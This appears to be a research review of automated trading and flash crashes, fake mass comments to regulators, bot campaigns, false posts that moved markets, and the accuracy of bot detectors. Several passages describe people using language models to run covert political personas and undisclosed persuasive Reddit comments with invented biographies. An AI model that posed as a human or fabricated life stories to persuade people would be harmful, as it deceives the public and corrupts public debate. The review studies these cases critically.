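High-frequency traders usually have no duty to keep buying when prices fall. *High frequency trading and extreme price movements* (Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues, 2018) examines whether they do so anyway, using trades on the Nasdaq exchange in 2008 and 2009. Nasdaq had identified 26 high-frequency firms and marked their side of each trade. The researchers divided trading in the shares of 40 large companies into 45.2 million ten-second intervals and selected the 0.1 per cent with the biggest price moves, after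 allowing for movements in the market as a whole. These 45,200 moves averaged 0.48 per cent, more than 17 times the normal size. Two-thirds of them were between September and November 2008, at the height of the financial crisis.

In a typical extreme move, the high-frequency firms traded 2,296 shares in the direction of the move by taking other traders' waiting orders, and 2,539 shares against it through their own waiting orders. They therefore traded a net 243 shares against the move. This net amount was higher in the largest quarter of moves (546 shares) than in the smallest quarter (116), so the firms did not withdraw from larger moves.

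The firms' effect depended on how many stocks were moving. When only one stock made an extreme move, the firms absorbed 1,296 shares. When two or more did so in the same ten seconds, as happened in 57 per cent of cases, the firms added 549 shares to the pressure in each case. Weighted by frequency, the two figures give roughly the overall 243, so the firms' stabilising effect in the full sample came entirely from moves in single stocks. Their net effect was about zero when two stocks moved, and they added to the pressure when three or more did.

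The researchers think risk limits are the likely explanation. In moves that involved ten stocks, the firms built up a position of only 796 shares in each, but 7,960 in total, about six times as many as in a single-stock move. If prices turned sharply against them, the firms together stood to lose $287 over the next ten seconds in ordinary intervals, $936 when one stock moved and over $5,000 when more than ten did. These are rough estimates, because the data don't include individual firms' holdings.

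If this explanation is right, risk limits remove buyers just when many prices are falling together, as trading firms' separate pauses did in the Flash Crash. However, while the firms tend to trade in the direction of price changes in normal trading, they did so less in the multi-share moves than is usual for changes of that size. The study also found little evidence that they had started the moves, since they were trading in the opposite direction in the ten seconds beforehand.

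This study had no outside change, like autoquote, to help separate cause from effect. Nasdaq also handled only 30 to 40 per cent of trading in these shares, so the firms could have been buying there while selling elsewhere, although the researchers thought this unlikely.

Desagre, Laly and colleagues (2019) reached the opposite conclusion for shorter moves in a preprint on 74 Nasdaq shares. They found that during extreme moves of 1.5 seconds, high-frequency traders significantly worsened the fall, while slower traders helped support the price. Brogaard and colleagues also looked second by second and found high-frequency firms slightly resisting the move throughout. This makes it unlikely that the studies differ because the programs sell in the first second and buy back over the next nine. Desagre and colleagues included small and medium-sized companies, whose shares trade less often, which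 may explain some of the difference. It is still unclear whether high-frequency traders calm or worsen moves this short.

### Price spikes too fast for people

Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2013) counted 18,520 very fast crashes and spikes in share prices between 2006 and 2011. According to *Modeling systemic risks in financial markets* (2013), a crash meant that the price fell at least ten times in a row and lost at least 0.8 per cent within 1.5 seconds. Over five or six years, the count averages between 12 and 15 events per trading day across all the shares.

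Johnson and colleagues interpreted these events as a sign of a new kind of market. In an earlier version, *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), they reported that the sizes of events lasting more than a second roughly followed a power law, meaning that doubling the size always makes an event rarer by the same factor. The pattern did not hold when they included shorter events. They proposed that at timescales below about human reaction time, the market changes from a mixed phase, in which people have time to assess information and act, to an all-machine phase, in which programs alone determine prices. Spikes were about as frequent as crashes, which they took as evidence that a rule applying only to falling prices could not fully explain the events.

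A single large order can push a price through ten levels in a fraction of a second, so a different pattern at short durations does not prove that programs were reacting to each other. Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, studied the events in the four most volatile months of the same period and blamed market rules. US shares trade on several exchanges at once, and under Regulation NMS an order generally may not trade at a worse price than another exchange is displaying. This protection covers only the best price on each exchange, so a trader can use an "intermarket sweep order" to take the protected quotes everywhere and then continue down the order book of one exchange.

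Suppose someone wants to sell 400 shares at once. Exchange A has buyers for 100 shares at each of $1.50, $1.45 and $1.40. Exchange B has buyers for 100 at $1.50 and 500 at $1.49. The seller must fill B's best bid, but may send the other 300 shares to A, where the last 100 sell for $1.40. The price on A falls 6.7 per cent, even though B still has buyers for 500 shares at $1.49.

Sweep orders work the same way for buyers and sellers, so they can explain both spikes and crashes, which is consistent with the symmetry that Johnson and colleagues observed. If Golub and colleagues are right, most of the price move in many of these events would have happened even if no other trader had reacted, so those events were not small systemic failures. But Golub and colleagues also found that the events reduced liquidity, which suggests that other traders reacted afterwards.

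In *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025) play down the role of both automated trading and sweep orders. They applied nearly the same definition to 100 heavily traded US shares in each of two years and found 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. Of the 2021 events, 492 occurred on 28 January, during a short squeeze, in which traders who had bet on falling prices rushed to buy shares back. Without that day, the 2021 count was still 84 per cent higher than in 2014, but only 81 shares were in both samples, and two years of data are too few to establish a trend.

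The spread usually widened before an event began, and the largest price jumps tended to occur with little trading. Most events took place just after the market opened or after it closed at 4 p.m., when order books are filling up or emptying. Henrichs and colleagues conclude that cancelled orders leave gaps in the book and that a market order then moves the price across one of them. They think it makes no difference whether a person or a program cancels the orders.

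Their data can't fully support that last step because it doesn't identify the traders. The researchers rely on the similarity between years in which high-frequency traders had different shares of the market, but algorithms were already common in all of those years. Programs may still cancel orders faster than people would, or cancel more of them at once. Testing this would require the full order book, with each order labeled by trader.

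### How far the evidence supports both claims

The evidence that automated trading improves markets on most days is stronger than the evidence that it makes them more fragile on rare days. The autoquote study showed that automated trading caused the improvement for large US shares, and the currency study supports the same conclusion. The best finding on fragility is that high-frequency traders supported prices when one share moved sharply but not when several did, which is narrower than the usual claim.

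Showing that automation made markets more fragile also requires knowing what human dealers would have done in the same seconds. They might have done no better, since banks and human traders also pulled back in 2014 and 2016. A rollout like autoquote could show this if it coincided with a crash, but crashes are too rare for researchers to plan on that. Small price moves are a poor substitute, since those that Brogaard and colleagues studied averaged half a per cent, while the E-mini lost more than 5 per cent in a few minutes in 2010.

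None of these datasets shows whether a program followed fixed rules, learned from data or used a language model, and the Nasdaq and currency records predate language-model agents by more than a decade. AI agents may still show the behaviour that Brogaard and colleagues attribute to risk limits. Firms will probably cap the losses of AI agents that trade their money, and when many prices fall together, agents built on quite different models could reach their caps within the same few seconds.

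## Case reports of bot campaigns and of false posts that moved markets

When investigators of an online campaign have no price data, they usually count its posts and accounts, which measures only how active the campaign was. To show that it disrupted anything, they also need evidence that people or institutions acted differently because of it. Such evidence is scarce even for the largest known case.

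### Eighteen million fake comments

In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which since 2015 had barred internet providers from blocking or slowing websites, or charging extra for faster delivery. The FCC received more than 22 million public comments on the proposal. US agencies usually have to invite public comment before they change a rule, but they rarely receive as many as 100,000 comments, according to *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (Marcum and Paine, 2026).

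In May 2021, New York Attorney General Letitia James published the results of a long investigation, which found that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake. Arbel (2021), in *New York Attorney General*, gives the breakdown.

| Who produced the fake comments | Number | Position on the repeal |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing firms working for the broadband industry | More than 8.5 million | For |
| One 19-year-old student in California | More than 7.7 million | Against |
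| Unknown, many with addresses outside the US | More than 1.6 million | Against |

The industry paid for the comments through Broadband for America, a group whose members include AT&T and Comcast. The group spent $4.2 million, or about 50 cents for each fake comment. The plan was for marketing firms to find real supporters by advertising rewards, such as discounted children's films, and inviting people who signed up for one to join the campaign. This technique, called co-registration, accounted for nearly 80 per cent of the industry's fake comments, according to Law & Crime.

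Almost none of the firms asked the people whose names they used. They copied names and addresses they had bought or collected months or years earlier for other purposes (New Statesman, 2021), and one firm used stolen data that had been put online. One comment used the name of a man who had died seven years earlier. The firm Fluent was responsible for about 4.8 million of the comments, and LCX and Lead ID each invented responses for 1.5 million people (Insurance Journal, 2023).

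The investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies or their lobbying firm had direct knowledge of the fraud, though the campaign's organisers had ignored warning signs. Six marketing firms agreed to pay about $5 million in total. Some had used the same methods elsewhere. LCX, for example, fabricated responses that were used in about 900,000 comments to two other federal agencies.

The student had almost no budget. He combined a website that generates false names with a disposable email service, according to TidBITS (2021). The FCC's form was supposed to check email addresses, but Hitlin, Olmstead and Toor (2017), in *Public Comments to the Federal Communications Commission About Net Neutrality*, could confirm this check for only 3 per cent of the comments. More than 7,500 comments gave the address example@example.com.

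The cheaper forgery was also much easier to spot. While the FCC was still deciding, Hitlin and colleagues at the Pew Research Center counted over 8 million comments from disposable email addresses, most of them presumably the student's. The industry's fakes carried the details of real people. Hundreds of thousands of them shared the same text, but so do genuine form letters. It took investigators with legal powers to tell a supporter who had clicked "send" from a person whose name a firm had copied, because a researcher with only the public file could not distinguish them.

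When many comments arrive at the same moment, the timestamp is good evidence that software delivered them but poor evidence that nobody wrote them. At 2:57:15 p.m. on 19 July 2017, the FCC's system recorded 475,482 comments in a single second, almost all of them against the repeal. Hitlin and colleagues concluded from such bursts that the submissions were probably automated. But the comments would also share a timestamp if an advocacy group had collected names on its website for a week and then submitted them in one file, and most of these comments used wording from a campaign website.

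### What the fake comments changed

About 9.3 million of the fake comments opposed the repeal and 8.5 million supported it, so they nearly cancelled out. The total therefore misled people more about how many had taken part than about which side was ahead. The fake comments also made it hard to pick out the four million or so that the investigators did not find to be fake.

The data scientist Jeff Kao tried to recover part of what those people had written by removing form letters and suspected fraud, which left about 800,000 comments, according to Stanford CIS's *#NetNeutrality*. Ryan Singel, a fellow at Stanford, concluded that 99.7 per cent of these supported keeping the rules. Education Week (2018) explains that this figure comes from a manual review of 1,000 comments, all but three of which opposed the repeal. It doesn't measure public opinion, or even the views of everyone who genuinely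 commented, because Kao's filter also removed real people who had signed a form letter. But it suggests that the industry's 8.5 million fake comments made the repeal appear to have popular support that it lacked among people who wrote in their own words.

The FCC voted for the repeal on 14 December 2017. The next month, its chairman, Ajit Pai, told senators in letters published by the FCC (2018) that comments under false names had not affected the decision. He wrote that the agency does not tally comments and had not relied on any that stated a preference without giving reasons. The Gulf Times reported that the final order had already rejected calls for a delay on the same grounds. Pai had an obvious interest in denying any effect, but his explanation fits the law. Marcum and Paine, who both used to handle public comments for the government, point out that the relevant statute does not require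 agencies to consider how many comments they receive.

Harold Feld, in ProMarket (2021), thinks this view is far too narrow. He argues that agency experts may ignore the numbers, but political appointees and members of Congress care whether a policy is popular, and journalists report the totals. He criticises the Administrative Conference of the United States' *Mass, Computer-Generated, and Fraudulent Comments* (2021) for relying largely on what agency staff said about their own work. Feld's organisation, Public Knowledge, had campaigned against the repeal, but he can cite the industry's own documents, according to which the comments would give Pai "volume and intellectual cover".

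Those documents prove that the companies expected the comments to matter, but not that the comments had any effect. The FCC had proposed the repeal before any of them were submitted. The best-supported harms are to the consultation, which could no longer be used to gauge public opinion, and to the people whose names the firms used.

The only sudden failure came on the night of 7 May 2017, when the FCC's website became hard to reach after the comedian John Oliver urged his television audience to comment. The agency blamed a cyberattack, but its inspector general concluded in 2018 that the traffic had come mainly from Oliver's viewers.

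### Fake crowds since 2025

Recent public consultations show how easily people now attribute suspicious mass comments to AI. In June 2025 the Los Angeles area's air quality regulator voted 7–5 against fees on gas heaters. It had received more than 20,000 emails opposing the fees through CiviClick, which advertised itself as an AI-powered advocacy platform. Government Technology reprinted a Los Angeles Times article under the headline *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, but the evidence that AI generated the comments, or that they swayed the vote, is thin.

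Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that CiviClick's chief executive has since denied using AI in this campaign. The regulator's staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders and got five replies. Two people confirmed their letters and three knew nothing about them. These replies show that some of the emails were false, but not how many, and the agency calls the result inconclusive. People inside the agency thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the vote. But almost 40 local governments had also objected, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue over any ban or penalty on gas appliances.

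In a 2026 consultation on pension investments, about 12,000 of some 47,000 comments appeared to be the work of one campaign, according to The Paypers' *401(k) rule comments draw congressional probe call*. They followed five templates, arrived in nearly equal daily numbers for a week and then stopped. The Daily Beast's *Trump Busted Getting a Boost From Dead People* names two dead women among the supposed authors. The repeated templates suggest that the campaign made little or no use of a language model, which could have written 12,000 different comments.

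On 24 May 2017 the FCC received 86,237 comments in one second, no two exactly the same. They apparently came from a program that varied the wording by recombining stock phrases, which doesn't require a language model. Pew's researchers could still recognise the pattern. A modern model would leave a much fainter one, so investigators probably catch mainly the careless campaigns, and the known cases may badly understate how many comments are written by AI.

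A person could also fake a crowd without writing any comments. Until September 2026, the US government's comment website asked anyone who attached a file how many people the file represented, and added the answer to the public comment count. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, tested this on one consultation, and the count rose from 310 to over a million by the next day. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a proposed rule about research grants when the true number was about 164,000.

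### The Internet Research Agency

People ran most of the best-known accounts in the Russian campaign around the 2016 US election, though it is often described as an army of bots. The Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg, paid staff to pose as Americans online. According to the US indictment of February 2018, it employed hundreds of people, and more than 80 of them were working on the American operation by July 2016.

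Robert Mueller, the special counsel who investigated Russian interference, reported in 2019 that Facebook had identified 470 of the company's accounts, which had made about 80,000 posts between January 2015 and August 2017, and that Twitter had identified 3,814. He wrote that employees ran some accounts as individual characters, while the company used a separate network of automated accounts to amplify posts. Twitter also found 50,258 automated accounts, not necessarily the company's, that it linked to Russia and that had posted about the election. They made up about 0.016 per cent of all Twitter accounts at the time.

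Facebook estimated that up to 126 million people might have had at least one of the posts in their feeds over a period of more than two years, whether or not they read it. Many of the posts were not about the election. Twitter counted about 176,000 tweets from the company's accounts in the ten weeks before the vote, of which 8.4 per cent, or fewer than 15,000, concerned the election. These figures do not measure any effect on voters, which researchers have had to study separately.

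The Mueller report documented some cases in which people acted because of false accounts. Internet Research Agency employees posing as American activists organised dozens of rallies in the United States and recruited real people to run them. Some rallies drew hundreds of participants, and others drew few or none. These numbers were tiny compared with the 126 million people the accounts may have reached on Facebook, and organising the rallies depended on staff who could hold a conversation.

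### Language models take over the conversation

Running many political personas online no longer requires a large staff. In April 2025 Anthropic described a commercial operation that had used its Claude models to run more than 100 political characters on Facebook and X. The operators used Claude to write replies in each character's voice and to decide when an account should comment, like or repost. The accounts were therefore close to language-model agents, although people had set up the campaign and chosen its aims.

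Anthropic reported that the accounts had interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, but that none of their posts had gone viral. The operators seem to have preferred maintaining long-lived accounts that expressed moderate views to attracting sudden attention. The report is good evidence that such networks exist but weak evidence of their effects. Anthropic, whose product the operators misused, could see their instructions to the model but not how the posts affected readers' thinking.

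Researchers at the University of Zurich tried to measure how persuasive language models are, without telling the people they were trying to persuade. They used r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with about four million members, where users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Users award a "delta" to a commenter who changes their mind. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the researchers posted more than 1,700 comments written by language models. Some comments were based only on the post. Others were tailored to the poster's age, sex, politics and other traits, which a second model had guessed from the poster's earlier posts. A third group came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas.

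In a draft paper, the researchers reported that their comments earned deltas at three to six times the rate of human comments. The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, after the researchers told them about it. Members had not consented, and the forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments. The models had also invented biographies, including those of a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The researchers said that disclosure would have made the study impossible, that they had read every comment before posting it, and that society needed to know about the danger. After protests, they decided not to publish the paper.

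The three-to-six-fold figure has never passed peer review, and it has deeper problems. The human commenters were not a control group, because they chose which posts to answer and many may have written a line or two with no serious hope of winning a delta. The invented biographies make it impossible to tell whether readers were persuaded by better arguments or by a false life story, which a human liar could also have supplied. A delta shows that someone said they had changed their mind in a forum that rewards open-mindedness, and nobody checked whether the change lasted a week.

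The study is more informative about concealment. Reddit had banned some of the accounts, but the moderators apparently did not know about the experiment until the researchers told them. Four months of undisclosed AI comments caused no visible breakdown in the forum. The disclosure did more damage because it gave members reason to wonder which of the other people they had argued with were machines. This is a third-order difference in Tsvetkova and colleagues' framework.

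### From a post to a price

False posts about companies or governments are easier to assess, because a price records the response.

On 25 August 2000 Mark Jakob sent a false press release about Emulex, a maker of computer networking equipment, to a press release distribution service where he had once worked. According to the release, the chief executive had resigned, the company would restate its profits as losses, and the SEC was investigating. News services repeated the story. Wang and Saxena recount that Emulex's shares fell from over $100 to about $43 in 16 minutes, reducing its market value by $2.2 billion. Nasdaq then halted trading, and the shares recovered most of the loss that day. Jakob had bet that the shares would fall, and he later went to prison.

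At 1:07 p.m. on 23 April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report falsely that two explosions had hit the White House and President Obama was injured. The Dow fell by about 145 points, or 1 per cent, in roughly two minutes, and the S&P 500 companies briefly lost about $136 billion in value. Prices recovered within a few more minutes, after Associated Press staff said that they did not control the account.

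A fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon, probably made with AI, spread on Twitter on the morning of 22 May 2023. Several accounts that shared it had blue ticks, which Twitter by then sold to subscribers, and one of them posed as a Bloomberg news feed. The S&P 500 fell about 0.3 per cent and recovered within minutes. Moves of that size are common, so only the timing suggests that the picture caused the fall.

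The largest of these moves in dollar terms was a rise. On 7 April 2025, as share prices fell steeply over new US tariffs, accounts on X claimed that the president's adviser Kevin Hassett had said a 90-day pause in the tariffs was under consideration. In an interview that morning, Hassett had said only that the president would decide. CNBC repeated the claim on air, and Reuters then reported it, citing CNBC. Within about ten minutes, the S&P 500 went from a loss on the day to a gain of more than 3 per cent, which added over $2 trillion to share values. The White House called the report fake news, and most of the gain disappeared.

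| Episode | Source that traders trusted | Largest move | Time to the extreme | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emulex, 2000 | Press-release service, then news services | About −60%, one share | 16 minutes | Same day, after a halt |
| Associated Press, 2013 | Hacked account of a news agency | About −1%, Dow | About 2 minutes | A few minutes |
| Pentagon picture, 2023 | Accounts with paid blue ticks | About −0.3%, S&P 500 | Minutes | Minutes |
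| Tariff pause, 2025 | Posts on X, then CNBC and Reuters | From a loss to over +3%, S&P 500 | About 10 minutes | Most of it after the denial |

In each of these episodes, one account or news service that many traders already trusted was enough to move prices, without a crowd of bots. The traders acted alike because they were reading the same thing. Nearly all false posts probably fail to move prices, but these four cases can't show how often that happens, because people remember them for the price moves.

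It is unknown whether programs or people traded first in the three later cases. Many commentators blamed the 2013 fall on software that scans headlines for words such as "explosion". The speed of the fall is consistent with that, but a person can also read a twelve-word tweet and press "sell" in a few seconds. To settle the question, a researcher would need trading records that identify the accounts, like those Kirilenko and colleagues had for the Flash Crash, and a record of which accounts traded on automated news feeds. In 2000 few programs could read a press release, so people probably did most of the selling in Emulex, the steepest fall of the four. In 2025 journalists helped spread the false report, whether the first buyers were programs or people.

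The later steps probably involved both programs and people. Once a price starts to fall, a trend-following program sells without having processed the tweet, and a person who doubted the tweet may take the fall as confirmation, like the traders in Gennotte and Leland's model.

False prices seem to have lasted longer when the claim took longer to check. Reporters at the White House could tell almost at once that nothing had exploded. The tariff report was harder to refute because it concerned what officials were considering, and it was also plausible. Two days later the president did announce a 90-day pause for most countries, and the S&P 500 rose 9.5 per cent. An AI agent that reads news therefore has to check the source, because if it simply ignored surprising headlines it would also have missed the real announcement. Wang and Saxena found that three recent language models sold their whole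 position in response to the Emulex release.

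## Measurements of bots' share and influence in online debate

To measure how much of a debate comes from bots, researchers have to sort the accounts into bots and people. Platforms publish no complete list of bots, and some operators try to hide theirs. Nearly every figure therefore depends on a detector, a program that uses an account's public behaviour to estimate whether software is running it.

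### How detectors work and how often they are wrong

Botometer, built at Indiana University for Twitter, is the bot detector that social scientists have used most. It calculates over a thousand features of an account, such as its posting times, contacts and language, and compares them with those of accounts already labelled as bots or people. It then gives the account a score between 0 and 1. Researchers usually choose a threshold and count every account above it as a bot.

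Suppose 500 of the 10,000 accounts in a debate, or 5 per cent, are bots. A detector catches 90 per cent of the bots but also flags 10 per cent of the people, so it flags 450 bots and 950 people. About two-thirds of the flagged accounts are human because people outnumber bots 19 to 1. Counting every flagged account as a bot would give a bot share of 14 per cent, almost three times the true share. In a debate with no bots, the same detector would still flag 10 per cent of the accounts.

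If the error rates are known, simple arithmetic can correct the total. Let q be the share of accounts flagged, t the share of bots caught and e the share of people wrongly flagged. The true share of bots is then

(q − e) / (t − e),

which here gives (0.14 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.05. But the correction needs the value of e for this particular debate. If the detector in fact flags 12 per cent of the people and the researcher assumes 10, the corrected estimate comes out at 7.4 per cent instead of 5.

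Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, tested version 3 of the bot detector Botometer on 4,134 accounts every day for three months. The accounts belonged to members of the US Congress and the German parliament, openly declared bots, and a mixed group that Botometer's developers had labelled. The researchers weighted the sample so that 15 per cent of accounts were bots, to match an earlier estimate for Twitter as a whole. At a threshold of 0.76, which a study of German politics had used, 41 per cent of the accounts flagged as bots were human, and Botometer missed about 80 per cent of the bots. When German politicians were the only humans in the sample, 76 per cent of the flagged accounts were human.

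The first of these results means that Botometer flagged roughly 3,000 bots and 2,100 people per 100,000 accounts. It wrongly flagged only 2.5 per cent of the people, but those people made up two-fifths of the accounts it flagged. It flagged only 5 per cent of all accounts when 15 per cent were bots, so a bot count can be much too low even when it includes many people.

Published accuracy figures can hide this problem. Botometer's developers had reported a 0.94 probability that a randomly chosen bot scores higher than a randomly chosen person. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser got 0.85, and *Public Opinion Manipulation on Social Media* gives 0.99 for the next version. This probability doesn't depend on how common bots are, so researchers can't use it to work out how many of the flagged accounts are human. The scores also drifted over the three months, and 27 per cent of the openly declared bots in the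 main group were above the threshold on some days and below it on others.

Botometer's developers objected that some of the German politicians might have automated their accounts. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked the 27 politicians the tool had flagged as bots and found automation in only one case. Most of the others had hardly used their accounts. The 41 per cent figure still can't be applied to other debates, because politicians and self-declared bots are not typical users. The test is better evidence that researchers need to check a sample of flagged accounts by hand in each new debate.

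### Studies that find a large role for bots

In *Social bots distort the 2016 U.S. Presidential election online discussion* (2016), Bessi and Ferrara estimated that bots posted 19 per cent of the tweets about the election. They used an early version of Botometer, according to Rauchfleisch and Kaiser. The estimate does not measure how many people read the bots' tweets.

Shao, Ciampaglia and colleagues (2018), in *The spread of low-credibility content by social bots*, also studied how people responded. They collected 13.6 million tweets from May 2016 to March 2017 that linked to articles on 120 websites that fact-checkers and news organisations considered unreliable. In a random sample of 915 accounts that had shared such links, Botometer labelled 6 per cent as bots, and these accounts had posted 31 per cent of the tweets. On average, each posted about seven times as much as an account labelled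 human. But 6 per cent of the sample is only about 55 accounts, so a few very active ones could have changed the 31 per cent figure considerably.

Shao and colleagues describe two ways in which bots might make an article popular. Likely bots were most common among the accounts that shared an article in the first seconds after it appeared, and they tended to mention users with many followers. One account sent Donald Trump the same false claim about illegal votes 19 times. People did most of the retweeting, and they retweeted likely bots almost as often as they retweeted other people. When an article got more tweets from likely bots, it also got more from people, and human tweets rose more than proportionally. The researchers found no such pattern for articles from fact-checkers.

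"The spread of low-credibility content by social bots" (Shao et al., 2018) concludes that bots amplify low-credibility articles, which is plausible but not established. Its analysis of the first hour of sharing covered only the 1,000 most viral stories. A bot that posts every new article from a website will be early to share the ones that go viral and the ones that don't, so sharing a viral article early doesn't prove that the bot made it spread. An article that people find exciting may also attract more bots, because many bots repost what is already popular.

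Bots seem to have fed the conflict around the Catalan independence referendum of 1 October 2017. Stella, Ferrara and De Domenico analysed about 3.6 million tweets from the days around the vote in *Bots increase exposure to negative and inflammatory content in online social systems* (2018). They classified nearly one in three users as bots, and attributed 23.6 per cent of posts and 38.8 per cent of replies to them. The bots were less central in the network than people were, but they mainly targeted well-connected people. On the independence side, only bots made certain hostile associations between hashtags, including one that means "they are beasts".

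On benchmark data, the detector caught 99 per cent of bots but wrongly flagged 12 per cent of people. If those rates held in Catalonia, correcting for them reduces the estimated share of bots from "nearly one in three" to about one in four. The correction has a greater effect in the core of the network, where the researchers looked for the two political camps. They classified 18 per cent of the independence camp and 12 per cent of the opposing camp as bots. The corrected figure is about 7 per cent for the independence camp and zero for the opposing camp, because the detector would flag 12 per cent of a group made up entirely of people.

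Stella and colleagues also found that the bots mostly promoted content that people had written, such as news headlines, and that the bots' messages matched the tone of human messages in each camp. This weakens the claim that the bots inflamed the debate. Human messages turned sharply negative on the day of the vote, when police used force against voters, and the bots' messages to people also turned negative. The researchers showed that bots exposed people to hostile content, but they did not measure whether those people became more hostile as a result.

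*Bots, disinformation, and the first impeachment of U.S. President Donald Trump* reports a similar concentration in tweets about the impeachment. A few bots produced a disproportionate share of the content and generally shared lower-quality news than people did, though in less toxic language. Their estimated impact, based on a network measure rather than a survey of users' opinions, was highest on days with politically charged events.

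### Studies that find a smaller role

Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018) found in *The spread of true and false news online* that false news spread faster than true news on Twitter, even with likely bots excluded. According to a summary in *Bots are less central than verified accounts during contentious political events* (González-Bailón and De Domenico, 2021), bots sped up both kinds of news, and people were more likely to share false news.

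This is compatible with the finding that bots amplify low-credibility articles, because bots can spread false stories further without changing how far they spread relative to true ones. Suppose that without bots, a true story would get 100 shares and a false one 150, and that bots double both. The false story still gets one and a half times as many shares as the true one, so bots don't explain the gap, but they have added 150 shares of a false story. Shao and colleagues also point out that Vosoughi and colleagues studied only fact-checked stories and did not consider bots that reshared links first posted by people.

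González-Bailón and De Domenico studied Twitter activity around the Catalan referendum and France's Yellow Vest protests of 2018. They separated unverified bots from accounts that looked automated but that Twitter had verified as authentic and of public interest, most of which belonged to news organisations, journalists and public figures. These verified accounts were under 1 per cent of all accounts, but on average each received far more retweets than an unverified bot, even after the researchers adjusted for follower numbers. Bots retweeted others more than expected but were only slightly more central than ordinary people.

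The researchers also tested whether bots had changed which news outlets people saw. Outlets that were more prominent on Twitter than on the web had more bots retweeting them, but also more people. The share of bots among their retweeters was unrelated to their extra prominence.

An average per account can understate the importance of a large group. The verified accounts were so few that they attracted only a small fraction of all retweets, while the far more numerous bots interacted with more people in total. The number of bots is uncertain. The detector classified about four in ten accounts as unverified bots in both debates. For Catalonia, that is well above the earlier study's "nearly one in three", although De Domenico worked on both. The studies collected tweets over different periods and used different search terms, which may explain part of the difference.

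Verification doesn't make an account truthful, and González-Bailón and De Domenico note that prominent accounts also spread false claims. The false posts known to have moved share prices mostly came from sources that traders already trusted, which fits the finding that such accounts reach more people than bots do.

Only one of these studies connects what people saw with what they believed. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users several times during the 2016 election campaign and recorded which posts could have appeared in their feeds. Staff ran many of the agency's accounts by hand, so the study is only indirect evidence about bots.

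One per cent of respondents accounted for 70 per cent of the exposures to Russian accounts, and 10 per cent accounted for 98 per cent. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent's feed contained about four posts a day from Russian accounts, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. Respondents who called themselves strong Republicans had about nine times as many Russian posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents, and most of these Republicans presumably supported Trump already.

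Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in people's views on eight issues, in how polarised they thought the candidates were, or in how they voted. Because a small study can miss a real effect, the researchers also tested how large an effect they could rule out. For 17 of 18 measures of opinion, they ruled out effects above 0.2 standard deviations. Their estimate for the vote was a shift of 0.18 percentage points away from Trump, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.15 points against him to 0.78 points in his favour.

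Because exposure was so uneven, these results are less certain than one would expect from the sample size. One per cent of 1,496 is about 15 people, and each of them had well over 100 Russian posts a day in their feed, more than most people would read. Much of the evidence on heavy exposure therefore comes from a small group of committed partisans. The study did not assign people to see the posts, and it did not cover other platforms or the effects of the later publicity on trust in elections. It is good evidence that this campaign did not change many votes through Twitter, but weaker evidence about what a campaign would do if it reached undecided voters.

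### Activity, reach and changes of mind

*Measuring user engagement with low credibility media sources* attributes researchers' disagreement over bots' impact to the different cases they have studied. Findings differ less among studies that measured the same thing.

| Study | What the researchers measured | Main result | Type of measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bessi and Ferrara | Tweets about the 2016 US election | 19% came from bots | Activity |
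| Shao and colleagues | Tweets and retweets of low-credibility articles | 6% of accounts, labelled bots, posted 31% of tweets | Activity, some reach |
| Stella and colleagues | Posts and replies about the Catalan referendum | 23.6% of posts came from bots, which targeted well-connected people | Activity, some reach |
| Vosoughi and colleagues | Spread of true and false stories | False news spread faster even without bots | Reach |
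| González-Bailón and De Domenico | Retweets that each type of account received | Verified accounts were far ahead of bots | Reach |
| Eady and colleagues | Posts in feeds, opinions and votes | Few users had most of the exposure, with no meaningful link to opinions or votes | Reach, changes of mind |

The studies that find a large role for bots mainly measure bots' activity, while the others mainly measure what people see or think. Both groups can be right. If bots write 30 per cent of the posts in a debate, but each of their posts reaches a tenth as many readers as a person's, bots' posts make up only about 4 per cent of what people read.

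To show that bots caused a sudden failure in a debate, researchers would need to know how many people the bots' message reached before a correction did, what those people did next, and what would have happened without the bots.

A sudden failure does not require a lasting change of belief. Traders who sold on the false 2013 report about the White House may have changed their minds within minutes, but the price had still fallen. Eady and colleagues compared opinions months apart, so their null result doesn't rule out sudden failures.

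None of the six studies measured all of this. Stella and colleagues came closest on timing because they tracked the mood of the debate through the day of the vote, but events in the streets were also changing that mood. A researcher could isolate the bots' effect only if something unrelated to the news switched them off, such as a technical fault at the company that runs them.

### What happened when bots were removed

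Excluding bots from a dataset, as Vosoughi and colleagues did, doesn't show how the debate would have gone without bots, because the people in the data had already seen the bots' posts and reacted to them.

Shao and colleagues simulated deleting accounts one at a time from a network of 227,363 accounts that had shared links to low-credibility articles before the 2016 election. They measured how many retweets and articles were left. Deleting the most influential accounts, most of which were unlikely to be bots, worked best. But the researchers concluded that deleting the small percentage of accounts most likely to be bots would also nearly eliminate the links.

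The simulation probably overstates how much deleting bot accounts would reduce the spread of articles. Twitter's records link every retweet to the account that posted the original tweet, so deleting that account in the simulation also deletes all the retweets. On the real platform, some of the people who retweeted would have found the same article through another account, and the bots' operators could have opened new accounts.

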